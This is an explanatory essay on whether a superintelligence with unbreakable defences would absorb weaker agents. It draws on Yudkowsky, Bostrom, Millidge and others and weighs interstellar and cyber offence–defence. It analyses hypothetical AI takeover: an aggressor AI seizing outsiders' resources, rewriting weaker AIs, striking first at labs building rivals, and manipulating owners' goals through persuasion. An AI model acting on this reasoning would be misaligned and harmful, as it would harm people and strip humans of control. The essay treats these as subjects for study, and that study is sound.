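# Would a superintelligence with impregnable defences permanently dominate and absorb weaker agents?

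## The scenario and the claims it depends on

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far better than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks, including strategy and engineering. Much of the writing about such agents is about whether the first one would take control of the world. In a less familiar scenario, several superintelligences already exist, none can break another's defences, and one is aggressive. Because it cannot harm the others, it destroys or takes over everyone who lacks such defences. Whether this would happen, and whether the result would be permanent, depends on physics, military strategy, game theory and economics.

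Suppose three superintelligences, A, B and C, share the solar system. Each has its own mines, power plants and computers, and each has worked out that breaking into either of the others would take more resources than it has. B houses a billion humans inside its defences and looks after them. C spends its time on mathematics and ignores everyone. A wants as much matter and energy as it can get and does not care who is already using them. Everyone else lives outside the three sets of defences: the remaining humans, many weaker AIs, and a few research groups that would have built a fourth superintelligence next year. A takes their land, factories and computers, and rewrites the weaker AIs to work for it. B and C lose nothing, and neither intervenes. The three superintelligences and B's billion humans remain, and nobody outside their defences can build a fourth superintelligence.

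A multipolar future is one in which several independent agents hold power and none controls the rest. The opposite is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. The best-known route to a singleton is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Nobody in the example has one, because A, B and C each have an impregnable defence, meaning one that no existing rival or coalition of rivals can overcome with the resources available to them. This protection is narrower than the word "impregnable" suggests. A defence still counts if a new rival could overcome it, or if existing rivals could do so with ten times their available resources.

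The offence–defence balance is the amount of resources an attacker needs to overcome a defence built with a given amount of resources. If breaking a shield takes a hundred times the resources needed to build it, the setting is defence-dominant. A protected agent is one behind an impregnable defence, whether its own or another agent's, so B's humans count as protected although they could not defend themselves. An outsider is an agent that no such defence covers. A is the aggressor, the superintelligence that attacks or takes over others whenever it can. It absorbs the weaker AIs, which means that their independence ends, by takeover, rewriting or merger, while their resources or parts of them stay in use.

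### Where the scenario comes from

The scenario has no settled name. It comes from a paragraph in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length study of how to design an AI that benefits humans. Yudkowsky was discussing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in peaceful communities called polises. He objected that Egan never explains why the polises don't attack one another. He argued that one aggressor is enough for a war, that no shield then available could withstand a direct nuclear hit, and that whether attack or defence wins at the limit of achievable technology "could go either way".

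He then granted the polises perfect shields and found the result no better. A ruling class could torture trillions of minds behind its shield, and no one could stop it. New polises would also keep appearing. Yudkowsky supposed that every self-improving AI becomes the operating system of its own polis, and he listed a sequence of fifteen: twelve good AIs, two "evil solipsists" (presumably cruel to their own inhabitants and indifferent to everyone else), and finally an evil aggressor. The aggressor consumes everyone in the solar system who is not behind an existing superintelligence's defences, and the sequence ends.

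Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades comes up. If every new superintelligence has the same independent probability p of being an aggressor, the probability that none of the first n is one equals (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5 per cent, that is 49 per cent after fourteen arrivals and about 0.6 per cent after a hundred. But a deck certainly contains an ace of spades, whereas nobody knows p. If only four superintelligences ever arise, the same 5 per cent leaves an 81 per cent chance of no aggressor. The draws are also not independent if early arrivals can influence who builds the later ones, which twelve benevolent superintelligences would surely try to do. Yudkowsky doesn't explain why those twelve would do nothing while the fifteenth consumes its neighbours.

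His remedy was the Sysop, a single friendly superintelligence acting as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It would do what the inhabitants asked, except for things like killing another person, and it would block any attempt to build a torture polis. His glossary describes it as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". The Sysop Scenario is a singleton, and if impregnable defences are possible, it can be established by force only before rivals have them. If someone showed that the card problem and the torture problem did not exist, Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a Sysop would no longer hold.

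Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar futures in which the weak lose out without anyone having to attack them. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom assumes cheap machine substitutes for human workers, little regulation and strong protection of property rights. Wages then fall to about the price of the machines, possibly below what a human needs to live on, and the owners of capital receive all the income. Yudkowsky's scenario might follow if the property rights also disappeared.

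### Three endings

"Taking over" can mean any of three outcomes. Under sole rule, one agent controls everything, including the other superintelligences. In a closed multipolar order, several protected agents coexist and no outsiders remain. Under patronage, protected agents extend their defences to weaker ones, for payment or out of benevolence. The weaker agents become clients and stop being outsiders without being destroyed or absorbed.

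If several agents have impregnable defences, none of them can become sole ruler by conquest. According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Agent A can secure its existence, but it has no supremacy over agents B and C and cannot tax or move them. Bostrom allows several singletons in one universe only if they are too far apart to affect one another, and these three are neighbours. The scenario is therefore a closed multipolar order in which A dominates only outsiders.

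Sole rule could still come about in other ways. Bostrom's idea of a singleton includes a world whose powers have all converged on the same values, or one in which a self-enforcing moral code has spread to everyone. A reader's chapter summary, *Superintelligence* (2020), mentions two more routes from his book: a treaty among the superintelligences, and a second technological leap that gives one of them a decisive advantage. If such a leap broke the existing defences, they would have been only temporarily impregnable.

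The forum post *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* divides the stable results of the transition to advanced AI into unipolar, multipolar and existential catastrophe. This simpler scheme has no separate category for the closed multipolar order, because A's victory is multipolar for B and C but a catastrophe for everyone outside.

### Immunity is not the power to attack

The claim that a superintelligence could hurt any weaker agent needs its own argument, because it doesn't follow from the claim that nobody can hurt the superintelligence. A state with a perfect missile shield and no army, for example, is safe but cannot conquer anyone. Fourteen of Yudkowsky's fifteen AIs are in that position, or at least behave as if they were.

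Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, defines decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom does, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. A can counter every attack, but it can't counter B and C staying behind a shield, which they can do whenever they like. Takahashi also doubts that slightly better foresight would be enough to get ahead, because the computation needed for many problems grows polynomially or exponentially with their size. Extra computing power therefore generally yields only a logarithmic gain, and an agent would need a lead of orders of magnitude to be sure of its advantage.

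A must have an advantage over outsiders in particular. Let b be the most resources A can commit, and c(X) the resources A would need to overcome X. The scenario requires c(B) and c(C) to be greater than b. For an outsider X, it requires c(X) to be less than b and less than X's resources are worth to A. Meeting the first requirement does not ensure that the second is met, and may make it harder to meet. If shields are so strong and take so few resources to build that B can hold off everybody, a weaker AI or a human city might be able to build one too, or rent space behind B's. The setting therefore has to be defence-dominant, but some agents must be unable to get an effective defence, perhaps because only a superintelligence can design it or because it takes too long to build.

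Immunity helps an aggressor because its victims cannot strike back at its core. But the machines it sends to seize a city are outside its defences, where B or C could destroy them.

### Who expects one winner

Many specialists would reject the starting point, because they expect the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, to win outright. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts' published statements into three groups. Adherents of the dominance doctrine, such as the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, think automated AI research will turn a small lead into an insurmountable one, so that the leader could easily neutralise its opponents' defences while human operators still controlled the AI. Adherents of the extinction doctrine, such as Yudkowsky, largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they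 expect humans to lose control of it and likely face extinction or permanent disempowerment. Adherents of the replacement doctrine, such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, expect AI to take over much human work without enabling any one actor to prevail over all others.

The closed multipolar order fits none of these well. On the dominance view, rivals' defences would not hold. The extinction doctrine leaves the number of winners open, since it includes forecasts in which one system seizes power and others in which humans gradually hand control to many systems. On the replacement view, states and markets carry on, and no agent becomes strong enough to absorb everyone outside a few fortresses. The scenario combines the superhuman power that the dominance and extinction camps expect with a balance among the powerful that the dominance camp rules out. Amadori and colleagues sorted statements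 rather than surveying experts, so their paper cannot show how common each view is, and they note that many experts hedge across the categories. *Superintelligence 17* describes the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest advocate of multipolar outcomes. In 2005, Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not.

Part of this disagreement is about timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a first agent that attacks all potential rivals as soon as it can. An attack permanently disempowers anyone who has not yet mounted a defence and fails against anyone who has, so the model takes impregnable defences for granted. Let AT be the time needed to prepare an attack, DT the time needed to prepare a defence, and LT the time by which the second agent lags behind the first. One agent ends up alone if

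AT < LT + DT.

In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag is 60 units of time, the attack takes 6 and the defence takes 3, and a single winner is practically certain. In another, the lag is 15, the attack takes 30 and the defence still takes 3, and the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3 per cent. They argue provisionally that defence will take longer than attack and that the lag will be long, both of which favour a single winner.

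The same arithmetic shows which agents are protected and which are outsiders when there are more of them. With an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, a rival that starts 25 units after the aggressor has its shield up at 28, two units before the aggressor can attack. A rival that starts at 40 is an outsider, as is a human community that never builds a shield. Yudkowsky's aggressor is the last of fifteen to start, so the other fourteen have a head start, but people who never build shields are still unprotected.

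### The six claims

Six claims must be true for A to end up as it does in the example and remain so permanently.

1. Defences can be impregnable, for several agents at once and against coalitions as well as single rivals. Otherwise the strongest agent might take everything, which is sole rule.
2. The aggressor prefers taking to trading. An outsider that pays taxes or sells its work for a thousand years may be worth more intact than dismantled.
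3. Outsiders can neither resist nor bargain. They would not have to win a war, only to make themselves expensive to seize, or to own something that seizure would ruin.
4. No one protects them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that one superintelligence in ten shares human values, and conclude that humans would probably be safer among many than under one, since a tenth of the many would be on their side. This is Yudkowsky's card argument in reverse: the more arrivals there are, the likelier a protector becomes as well as an aggressor.
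5. Unowned resources go the same way. Most of the matter and energy within reach, other stars included, belongs to nobody, and B and C can claim it too. An agent might also come to dominate just by growing faster than the others, and Bostrom has warned separately about where unchecked evolutionary competition could lead.
6. The result lasts. The defences have to go on holding against technology that does not exist yet, and no new outsiders can appear, for instance by splitting off from B.

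If the six claims were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. They are not independent, though, and some conditions that make one claim more likely make another less likely. The stronger defences are and the fewer resources they need, the better the case that they are impregnable and that the final order would last. But if defences need few resources, B also needs fewer resources to take in the outsiders.

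## Attack and defence across interstellar distances

Impregnable defences, if they are possible, should be easiest to build where attackers have to travel furthest. In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed an extreme case, a war between two galaxies, and concluded that the defender has a strong advantage. Rob Wiblin, of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, retold the argument in a 2026 video. Both say that destroying a prepared defender would take far more energy than the defender needs to survive.

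Millidge imagines a war between two Kardashev III civilisations, which can each use the energy of every star in their galaxy. One occupies the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Their resources are about equal, and neither has anything useful left to invent. Millidge assumes no faster-than-light travel, wormholes or time machines. He leaves out diplomacy, coalitions, spying and hacking, though he suspects that hacking would favour the defender too. The attacker's weapons are lasers, projectiles moving at close to the speed of light, and invasion fleets.

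### Lasers

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors that catches most of a star's light. The attacker has one around each of its stars, and in wartime the collectors power lasers that all fire at the same point. Intergalactic space is so empty that the beam loses almost no energy on the way. Millidge and Wiblin both put its power at 10^35 watts, the output of about 260 million Suns. Blowing Earth apart against its own gravity takes about 10^32 joules. Wiblin says the beam would do this in a few microseconds, but his own figures give about a millisecond. Earth would get no warning, because no signal that the lasers had fired could arrive before the beam.

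The claim that such a beam could be precise needs a larger correction. Millidge thinks the lasers could converge on a target a few hundred kilometres across, using apertures (the mirrors or arrays that the beam leaves from) thousands of kilometres wide. But every beam spreads by diffraction. The radius of the spot it makes is

r = 1.22 λL/D,

where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the aperture. For a wavelength of 1 micrometre and an aperture of 1,000 km, the spot in the other galaxy has a radius of about 29 million km, 75 times the distance from Earth to the Moon. Shrinking it to 300 km takes an aperture of about 10^11 metres, or two-thirds of the distance from Earth to the Sun. Oddly, Millidge gets this right for telescopes. He calculates that seeing a 1-km feature in Andromeda would take a telescope array about 100 times as wide as the Earth–Sun distance, and that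 is what the same formula gives for visible light.

A precise intergalactic laser is therefore on the scale of a Dyson sphere. Its emitters would have to stay in phase to within a fraction of a micrometre across 100 million km. They would also have to fill most of the area they span, since an array with large gaps sends much of its power outside the central spot.

An imprecise beam would still be deadly. If 10^35 watts were spread over a disc 29 million km in radius, the intensity would be about 4 × 10^13 watts per square metre, nearly 30 billion times that of sunlight at Earth. The planet would absorb enough energy to break apart in about six hours, compared with a millisecond under a precise beam.

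The time light takes to travel protects a defender from lasers. Gunners in Andromeda see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam needs another 2.5 million years to get there. Stars and planets follow predictable orbits over those 5 million years, but a space habitat can change course. If it changed its velocity by 1 km per second at the start, it could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of where the gunners expect it.

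The attacker could sweep the whole galaxy instead of aiming. Vaporising a steel plate 17 cm thick takes roughly 10^10 joules per square metre. A 10^35-watt beam would need about two billion years to deliver that much energy to every square metre of a disc 100,000 light-years wide. Making the beam wider or narrower wouldn't shorten this time, because the total energy required stays the same.

### Relativistic projectiles

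The second weapon is a solid object travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light, c. Its kinetic energy is

E = (γ − 1)mc², with γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²).

At 0.9c, a projectile has a kinetic energy of about 1.2 × 10^17 joules per kilogram, equal to 28 megatons of TNT, so it needs no explosive. Unlike a laser beam, it can carry sensors and small engines. In the last tens of thousands of years of its flight, it can survey the defender's galaxy, pick out a moving habitat and steer into it.

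A projectile travels more slowly than light, so a defender who sees the launch has time to react. The warning time is L/v − L/c, the difference between the projectile's travel time and light's, where L is the distance, v is the projectile's speed and c is the speed of light. Between the Sun and its nearest star, Proxima Centauri, L is 4.2 light-years.

| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Warning from Andromeda | Warning from Proxima Centauri |
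|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9c | 1.2 × 10^17 J | 280,000 years | 5.6 months |
| 0.99c | 5.5 × 10^17 J | 25,000 years | 15 days |
| 0.999c | 1.9 × 10^18 J | 2,500 years | 37 hours |

Millidge and Wiblin give a warning time of 250,000 years for a projectile at 0.9c, which is roughly right, but neither works out the warning at higher speeds. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c cuts the warning to an eleventh and takes less than five times the energy, so a patient attacker would surely do it. The defender would still have thousands of years of warning if the attack came from another galaxy, but only days if it came from a neighbouring star.

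The defender also has to detect the attack. Attackers could keep their projectiles cold and dark and radiate any heat away from the target, and a launch might go unnoticed amid a galaxy's other industrial activity. But a projectile is much bigger than intergalactic dust and much faster than almost any natural object. Collisions with the thin gas around the defender's galaxy, or with dust the defender had scattered there, would reveal it. Millidge thinks detection favours the defender but says this is not guaranteed.

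Once the defender has found a projectile, it only has to deflect it, not destroy it. At 0.9c, a projectile one light-hour away arrives in 4,000 seconds, and a sideways push of 250 metres per second is enough to make it miss by 1,000 km. At one light-year, 3 centimetres per second is enough. The defender can boil off part of the surface with a laser, and the escaping gas will push the projectile sideways. Diffraction favours the defender at this range, because the same 1,000-km aperture that lights up a 29-million-km disc in another galaxy makes a spot little more than a metre in radius at one light-hour. If the gas escapes at about 10 km per second, the 250-metre-per-second push takes roughly 3 million joules per kilogram of projectile, about 40 billion times less than the attacker used to launch it.

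The main argument for defence is that an interstellar projectile is, in Wiblin's phrase, "cheap to deflect, expensive to launch". But a projectile nudged early has time to steer back on course, so the defender must also blind its sensors or wreck its engines, or else push it late and hard.

The defence's other weak point is that it could be outnumbered, because launching projectiles also takes little energy for a whole galaxy. Millidge imagines the attacker firing trillions or quintillions of them. Launching a quintillion one-tonne projectiles would take about 1.2 × 10^38 joules, which a 10^35-watt power supply would produce in twenty minutes. Shared among a hundred billion stars, that makes ten million projectiles per star. Millidge guesses that the lasers around one star could deal with hundreds or thousands a second. At a thousand a second, ten million would take nearly three hours, so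 if they all arrived within an hour, most would get through. The lasers have energy to spare, but the defence is limited by how fast it can find and track targets, and nobody has a figure for that.

### Invasion fleets

Invaders who want to take a galaxy rather than wreck it have to stop when they get there. A rocket with exhaust speed u, arriving at speed v, must start braking with a mass of

[(1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c)]^(c/2u)

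times what finally arrives. With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, a fleet that arrives at 0.9c needs about 2.5 million tonnes for every tonne it lands. Even a perfect rocket that emits nothing but light needs 4.4 tonnes. Wiblin's estimate that the means of slowing down roughly doubles the load is much too kind to the invaders.

Braking also gives the attackers away, because their exhaust points straight at the defender for thousands of years. A magnetic sail, which slows a ship by dragging on the thin gas between the stars, saves fuel but heats the gas and makes it glow. The ships are also more fragile than plain projectiles, and their supply line is millions of light-years long, while the defender's factories are nearby.

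Millidge therefore gives invasion a role only late in a war. After a long bombardment, the attacker would send small probes to settle in the ruins and build copies of themselves from the wreckage. If the probes managed to build lasers, they could fire with a delay of hundreds or thousands of years instead of millions. The attacker would then no longer be fighting from a distance, and the defender would have lost its main advantage.

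### What a prepared defender does

The best defence is to be somewhere the attacker doesn't expect. A prepared civilisation would extract the hydrogen from its stars and divide it among billions of habitats on randomly changing orbits, giving each enough fusion fuel for billions of years. It would treat anything that has to stay near a star or the central black hole as expendable. Wiblin quotes Millidge, who compares attacking such a civilisation to trying "to punch holes in a fog". Millidge also suggests sheltering behind a black hole, but this is doubtful because the black hole's gravity would bend part of the beam around it and concentrate light directly behind it.

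Dispersal works only with sensors and defensive lasers, and the defender needs spares of both in places the attacker has not mapped. The defender also keeps some factories switched off and cold, since working ones give off heat that a distant telescope can detect. The ability to strike back increases the losses an attacker can expect from starting a war, though it doesn't protect anyone from the first attack.

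Finally, the defender has to find and destroy every self-replicating probe that gets past its defences. The attacker has the easier task, since one surviving probe can become millions. Wiblin thinks a galaxy-wide monitoring system could catch them all, provided it keeps working almost perfectly under bombardment.

A dispersed civilisation gives up some speed and depth of thought, even if no attack ever comes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a mind has to be compact to think fast. The civilisation also has to stay dispersed permanently, because a laser strike comes without warning and would leave it no time to scatter.

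### Too costly to attack, or impossible to defeat

Millidge concludes that the attacker would use more resources in the war than it would gain from the conquered galaxy. In his example, a paperclip maximiser (an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible) would end up with fewer paperclips if it invaded its neighbours than if it stayed in its own galaxy and turned that into paperclips.

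A defence is impregnable only if c(B), the resources needed to overcome B, exceeds everything A can commit. Millidge's economic argument shows only the weaker claim that c(B) exceeds what A would gain. That is enough to deter an aggressor that wants resources and weighs the gain against what it would use up, but not one that hates or fears its neighbour enough to attack whatever the losses. Millidge argues separately that an equal attacker is extremely unlikely ever to wipe out a prepared defender. But he expects the defender to suffer losses, perhaps large ones over time, and he allows that an attacker who didn't mind using up resources could keep up a siege indefinitely.

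The relative size of attacker and defender matters here too. An impregnable defence must, by definition, hold against coalitions, and ten galaxies attacking one would have ten times as many projectiles and could send them from many directions. The defender could still use lasers to deflect each projectile with a tiny fraction of the energy needed to launch it, but would have to find ten times as many.

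### Whether settling space leads to war

The philosopher Torres argued in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that the same distances would lead to constant war. In Torres's account, settlers on different worlds would evolve, or redesign themselves, into species that could no longer understand or trust one another. Each would arm to protect itself, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat and arm in turn. International relations theorists call this spiral the security dilemma. On Earth, a state with a monopoly on force can break it, but between the stars a police force would arrive decades late. A ship that left for the planet Gliese 581 d in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive in 2098, and confirmation would reach Earth in 2118.

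Torres doesn't think the threat of retaliation would keep the peace either. With billions of species, a victim might not know who had attacked it. Defences have often lagged behind new weapons, and when a weapon can destroy a civilisation, even a short lag can be fatal. So a species with no ill will might strike first because it fears what another may do later.

*Colder wars* (Branwen, 2009) also discusses the problem of identifying the attacker. Investigators can trace a nuclear bomb to its makers by the isotopes in its fallout, but an asteroid that one star system steals from a second and throws at a third carries no such signature. Millidge's war between two galaxies cannot test this point, because each galaxy has only one possible attacker.

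Branwen also thinks that defence against a thrown asteroid or moon is close to hopeless. He argues that shattering a billion tonnes of ice still leaves a billion tonnes of ice on its way. That is true close to the target, but if defenders break it up a light-year out, a fragment that picks up a sideways speed of 1 metre per second will miss Earth by tens of thousands of kilometres. Moons are harder to stop, but throwing one takes far more energy. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to half the speed of light would take the Sun's entire output for about 25,000 years, although a civilisation with 10^35 watts could supply the energy in under an hour. Branwen concedes that a network of telescopes with a massive laser would beat any half-plausible fleet of spaceships, but he isn't sure who would win if the asteroid had lasers of its own.

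In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Danaher reconstructs Torres's argument from a longer paper by Torres. The argument is that peace needs a common authority, no such authority can exist across interstellar space, and so settlers cannot rule out a catastrophic war. Danaher notes that this shows war is possible but not that it is likely. He expects isolation to reduce conflict, since colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about.

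The premise about authority is fairly strong for interstellar distances and weak for shorter ones. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can cope with messages that take up to about three months one way and armies that take up to about six. Gottlieb puts the edge of the governable region at roughly six light-months, though a three-month limit on messages would seem to halve that. Proxima Centauri is far outside either limit, but all the Sun's planets are inside both, so distance wouldn't explain why A, B and C had no common government there.

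Cirkovic (2018) replies to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calling interstellar warfare close to a contradiction in terms. He argues that the defenders of a planetary system would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate forces. Plunder wouldn't be worthwhile, because desperate defenders could destroy whatever the attacker had come for, and billions of stars would remain undefended even if settlers had taken 99 per cent of the galaxy. Fanatics could spread their creed more easily by radio than by sending an army.

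Cirkovic is also scathing about the weapons that Torres imagines. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, equivalent to converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. He estimates that such an attack would last tens or hundreds of millions of years. Millidge's 10^35-watt beam would need about 190 million years. This rules out galaxy-destroying weapons, but an attacker only has to destroy what its enemy has built, which takes far less energy.

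The weakest part of the reply is Cirkovic's expectation that societies of digital minds will leave aggression behind because it comes from natural selection. A superintelligence that wants more matter needs no inherited aggression to take it from someone else. Cirkovic himself writes that an AI that wants to maximise spaceships would quickly defeat a paperclip maximiser that started with the same resources. That is hard to reconcile with an overwhelming advantage for defenders, unless the spaceship maximiser attacks before the other has built its defences.

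### The exceptions describe the outsiders

Millidge and Cirkovic, who both argue that defence has the advantage, make nearly the same exception. Millidge says that an attacker could destroy a young or inexperienced civilisation with a single surprise strike, using far fewer resources than it would need against a mature one. Cirkovic excludes cases of "huge technological imbalance", which he thinks are possible between humans and aliens but very unlikely, if not impossible, between factions descended from humanity.

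Yudkowsky's scenario starts from that imbalance. The outsiders are far behind A in resources and technology. Most of them live on a planet whose position anyone can calculate millions of years ahead, and they have no network of sensors far from home and no lasers to deflect incoming objects. Wiblin describes present-day humanity this way and says it is at a point of maximal vulnerability. He thinks people could almost certainly have backups of civilisation on random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years. He considers that soon enough to guard against hostile aliens, since they have left Earth alone for a billion years. However, A is already in the solar system and could act next year.

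Torres's fear of a first strike also applies most strongly here. Striking first permanently removes a future rival if the target is a research group a year away from its own superintelligence, whereas most of a dispersed and mature opponent would survive and could strike back. A would have a reason to attack such a group even if it had no use for the group's land or computers, and a merely cautious superintelligence might too.

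This supports part of what the scenario assumes, that equals are very hard to destroy and unprepared parties are not. But the protection of equals depends heavily on the distance between them. Millidge thinks the defender has only a slight advantage between neighbouring solar systems or between factions that share a galaxy. A, B and C are closer still, only light-minutes or light-hours apart, and the outsiders live between them.

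## Attack and defence at close range

Inside a solar system, distance gives a defender very little protection. A projectile fired at 0.9c from as far away as the Sun is from Earth arrives 55 seconds after the light from its launch. At that range, a laser with a mirror 1 km wide can focus its beam on a spot less than 200 metres in radius. On a single planet, a missile arrives in about half an hour and a hostile message in a fraction of a second. To be safe from one another at these ranges, A, B and C need defences that rely on something other than distance.

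### Why more spending can favour the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio of attack spending to defence spending needed for a successful attack changes as both sides spend more. In their models of invasions and cyberattacks, extra spending on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. One common definition of the offence-defence balance instead implies a fixed ratio, so that if it takes $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, it takes $6 million to overcome a $2 million one.

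In the invasion model, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a border. The defender doesn't know which points the attacker will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly. Breaking through takes more than twice as many troops as the defender has at that point, and no point has room for more than one unit of attacking troops. Suppose each side has two units. The defender has a fifth of a unit at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses two-fifths of a unit at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has five units, the defender has half a unit at every point, and no attackers get through, because each point has room for only twice that many. An attacking coalition with a hundred units would do no better, because the same limit applies.

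An impregnable defence needs that property. However, the model has only one round, and a coalition that size could attack in waves. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that extra rounds wouldn't change the general pattern, but they haven't explored this in depth.

The result depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack fully, which they call saturation. They doubt that missile defence can reach it. If a defender fires k interceptors at each of m missiles, and each interceptor has a chance p of hitting, the expected number of missiles that get through is

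m(1 − p)^k.

If a defender fires one interceptor at each missile and 90 per cent of them hit, an average of one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 1,000 get through in an attack of 10,000. At that ratio, more spending on both sides makes things worse for the defender. Firing five interceptors at each of the 10,000 missiles would cut the expected number that get through to 0.1, if the misses were independent. But interceptors also get in one another's way, so a solid wall of them may be impossible. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drone swarms might be able to form one, since drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers each.

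### Running out of flaws

Saturation looks more achievable in software. Suppose a system contains N undiscovered flaws, and each unit of effort finds one on average until none are left. The attacker spends a, the defender spends d, and they search independently. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

min(N, a) × (N − min(N, d))/N.

With ten flaws, this comes to 0.9 if each side spends one unit, 2.5 if each spends five, and zero if each spends ten. Once the defender has spent ten, even an attacker with a thousand times its resources finds only flaws the defender already knows about. In a large system, however, finding nearly all the flaws isn't enough. If there are a million flaws and each side finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker has about 9,900 that the defender missed.

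Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, thinks defenders can find all the security flaws in their software. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a search with one of Anthropic's AI models, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in one release of Firefox. An early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to 271 in a release soon afterwards. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Firefox's chief technology officer called the defects "finite" and said that defenders could "finally find them all". A gloomier reading of the figures is that a program that looks nearly clean to one searcher may contain many flaws that a better one can find, though the second search may simply have been more thorough.

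Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumes that no new flaws appear. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models systems that keep changing, and finds that the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and the patching of them. A simplified version shows why. Let the defender discover flaws at a rate u and patch them at a rate w, while the number of attackers working on an unfixed flaw grows at a rate g. By the time of the fix, that number has grown on average by a factor of

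u/(u − g) × w/(w − g).

If u and w are both 2, the factor is 4 when g is 1 and 400 when g is 1.9. When g reaches 2, the average becomes infinite, because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract enormous numbers of attackers. Some exploits are still likely even on the safe side of the threshold, and one might be enough to take over a superintelligence.

The three superintelligences differ in how much they have to change. C, which does mathematics, could write a small, fixed program and spend centuries checking it. B has to keep adapting its systems to a billion people. A takes in other agents' computers, along with whatever flaws they contain.

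### The balance today

Neither attackers nor defenders have yet gained a clear advantage in cyber conflict. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that AI would strengthen some and weaken others. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also calls the future balance unclear. It describes a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which one AI system performed impressively but fell far short of finding and fixing every flaw. It found 77 per cent of the artificial flaws in 54 million lines of code and patched 61 per cent.

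In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended live systems in competitions that also scored them on keeping services running. When a defence counted as successful only if it preserved the service, the difference between attackers and defenders was not statistically significant. This result doesn't support the idea that attackers must always win, but it doesn't prove that the sides are equal.

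Outside competitions, the slow step is installing patches. The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities* relays industry estimates that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025, while the median time to finish installing a patch rose from 32 days to 43. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* nevertheless says defenders have at least a temporary advantage, citing a Google estimate that hackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of the flaws found. The Schneier on Security blog post *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) likewise says that AI favours defenders if they can get patches to users quickly.

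These figures are weak evidence about mature superintelligences. Patching is slow mostly because of human organisations and old code, and a superintelligence that runs its own machines could repair them all at once. But today's defenders also have a head start that neither side would have in a conflict between equals. Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers early access to its best flaw-finding model, and they found more than 129,000 flaws with it between April and July 2026.

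### Persuading the owner

A rival might not have to break the defences at all. Wei Dai's *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) responds to the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who had argued that the only useful questions about advanced AI were about computer security. Szabo's example was encryption, where each extra bit in a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key but adds almost nothing to the owner's work. Trying every 256-bit key would take about a trillion years at 10^35 watts, the power of Millidge's galactic laser, even if each try used only the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit at 3 degrees above absolute zero. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, but a longer key would make up for that. Szabo acknowledged that this security depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody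 has proved that such functions exist.

Dai, who wrote a popular open-source encryption library, thought that defenders were losing in every field of security except cryptography. He also asked what use an impregnable fortress would be if a hostile AI could change the owner's goals with a convincing but wrong philosophical argument. The AI might do the same to one of the owner's robot servants, which would still think it served the owner. Nobody can tell whether a mind is secure in this sense without knowing its goals. Dai concluded that complete security is about as hard to achieve as an AI that reliably shares human goals. Szabo replied that talk of an AI's goals was hopelessly vague, and that law was the other thing worth studying. But law needs an enforcer, and A, B and C don't have one.

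*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, on how well current AI persuades people. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved people relative to the control group, and how many more points the AI moved them.

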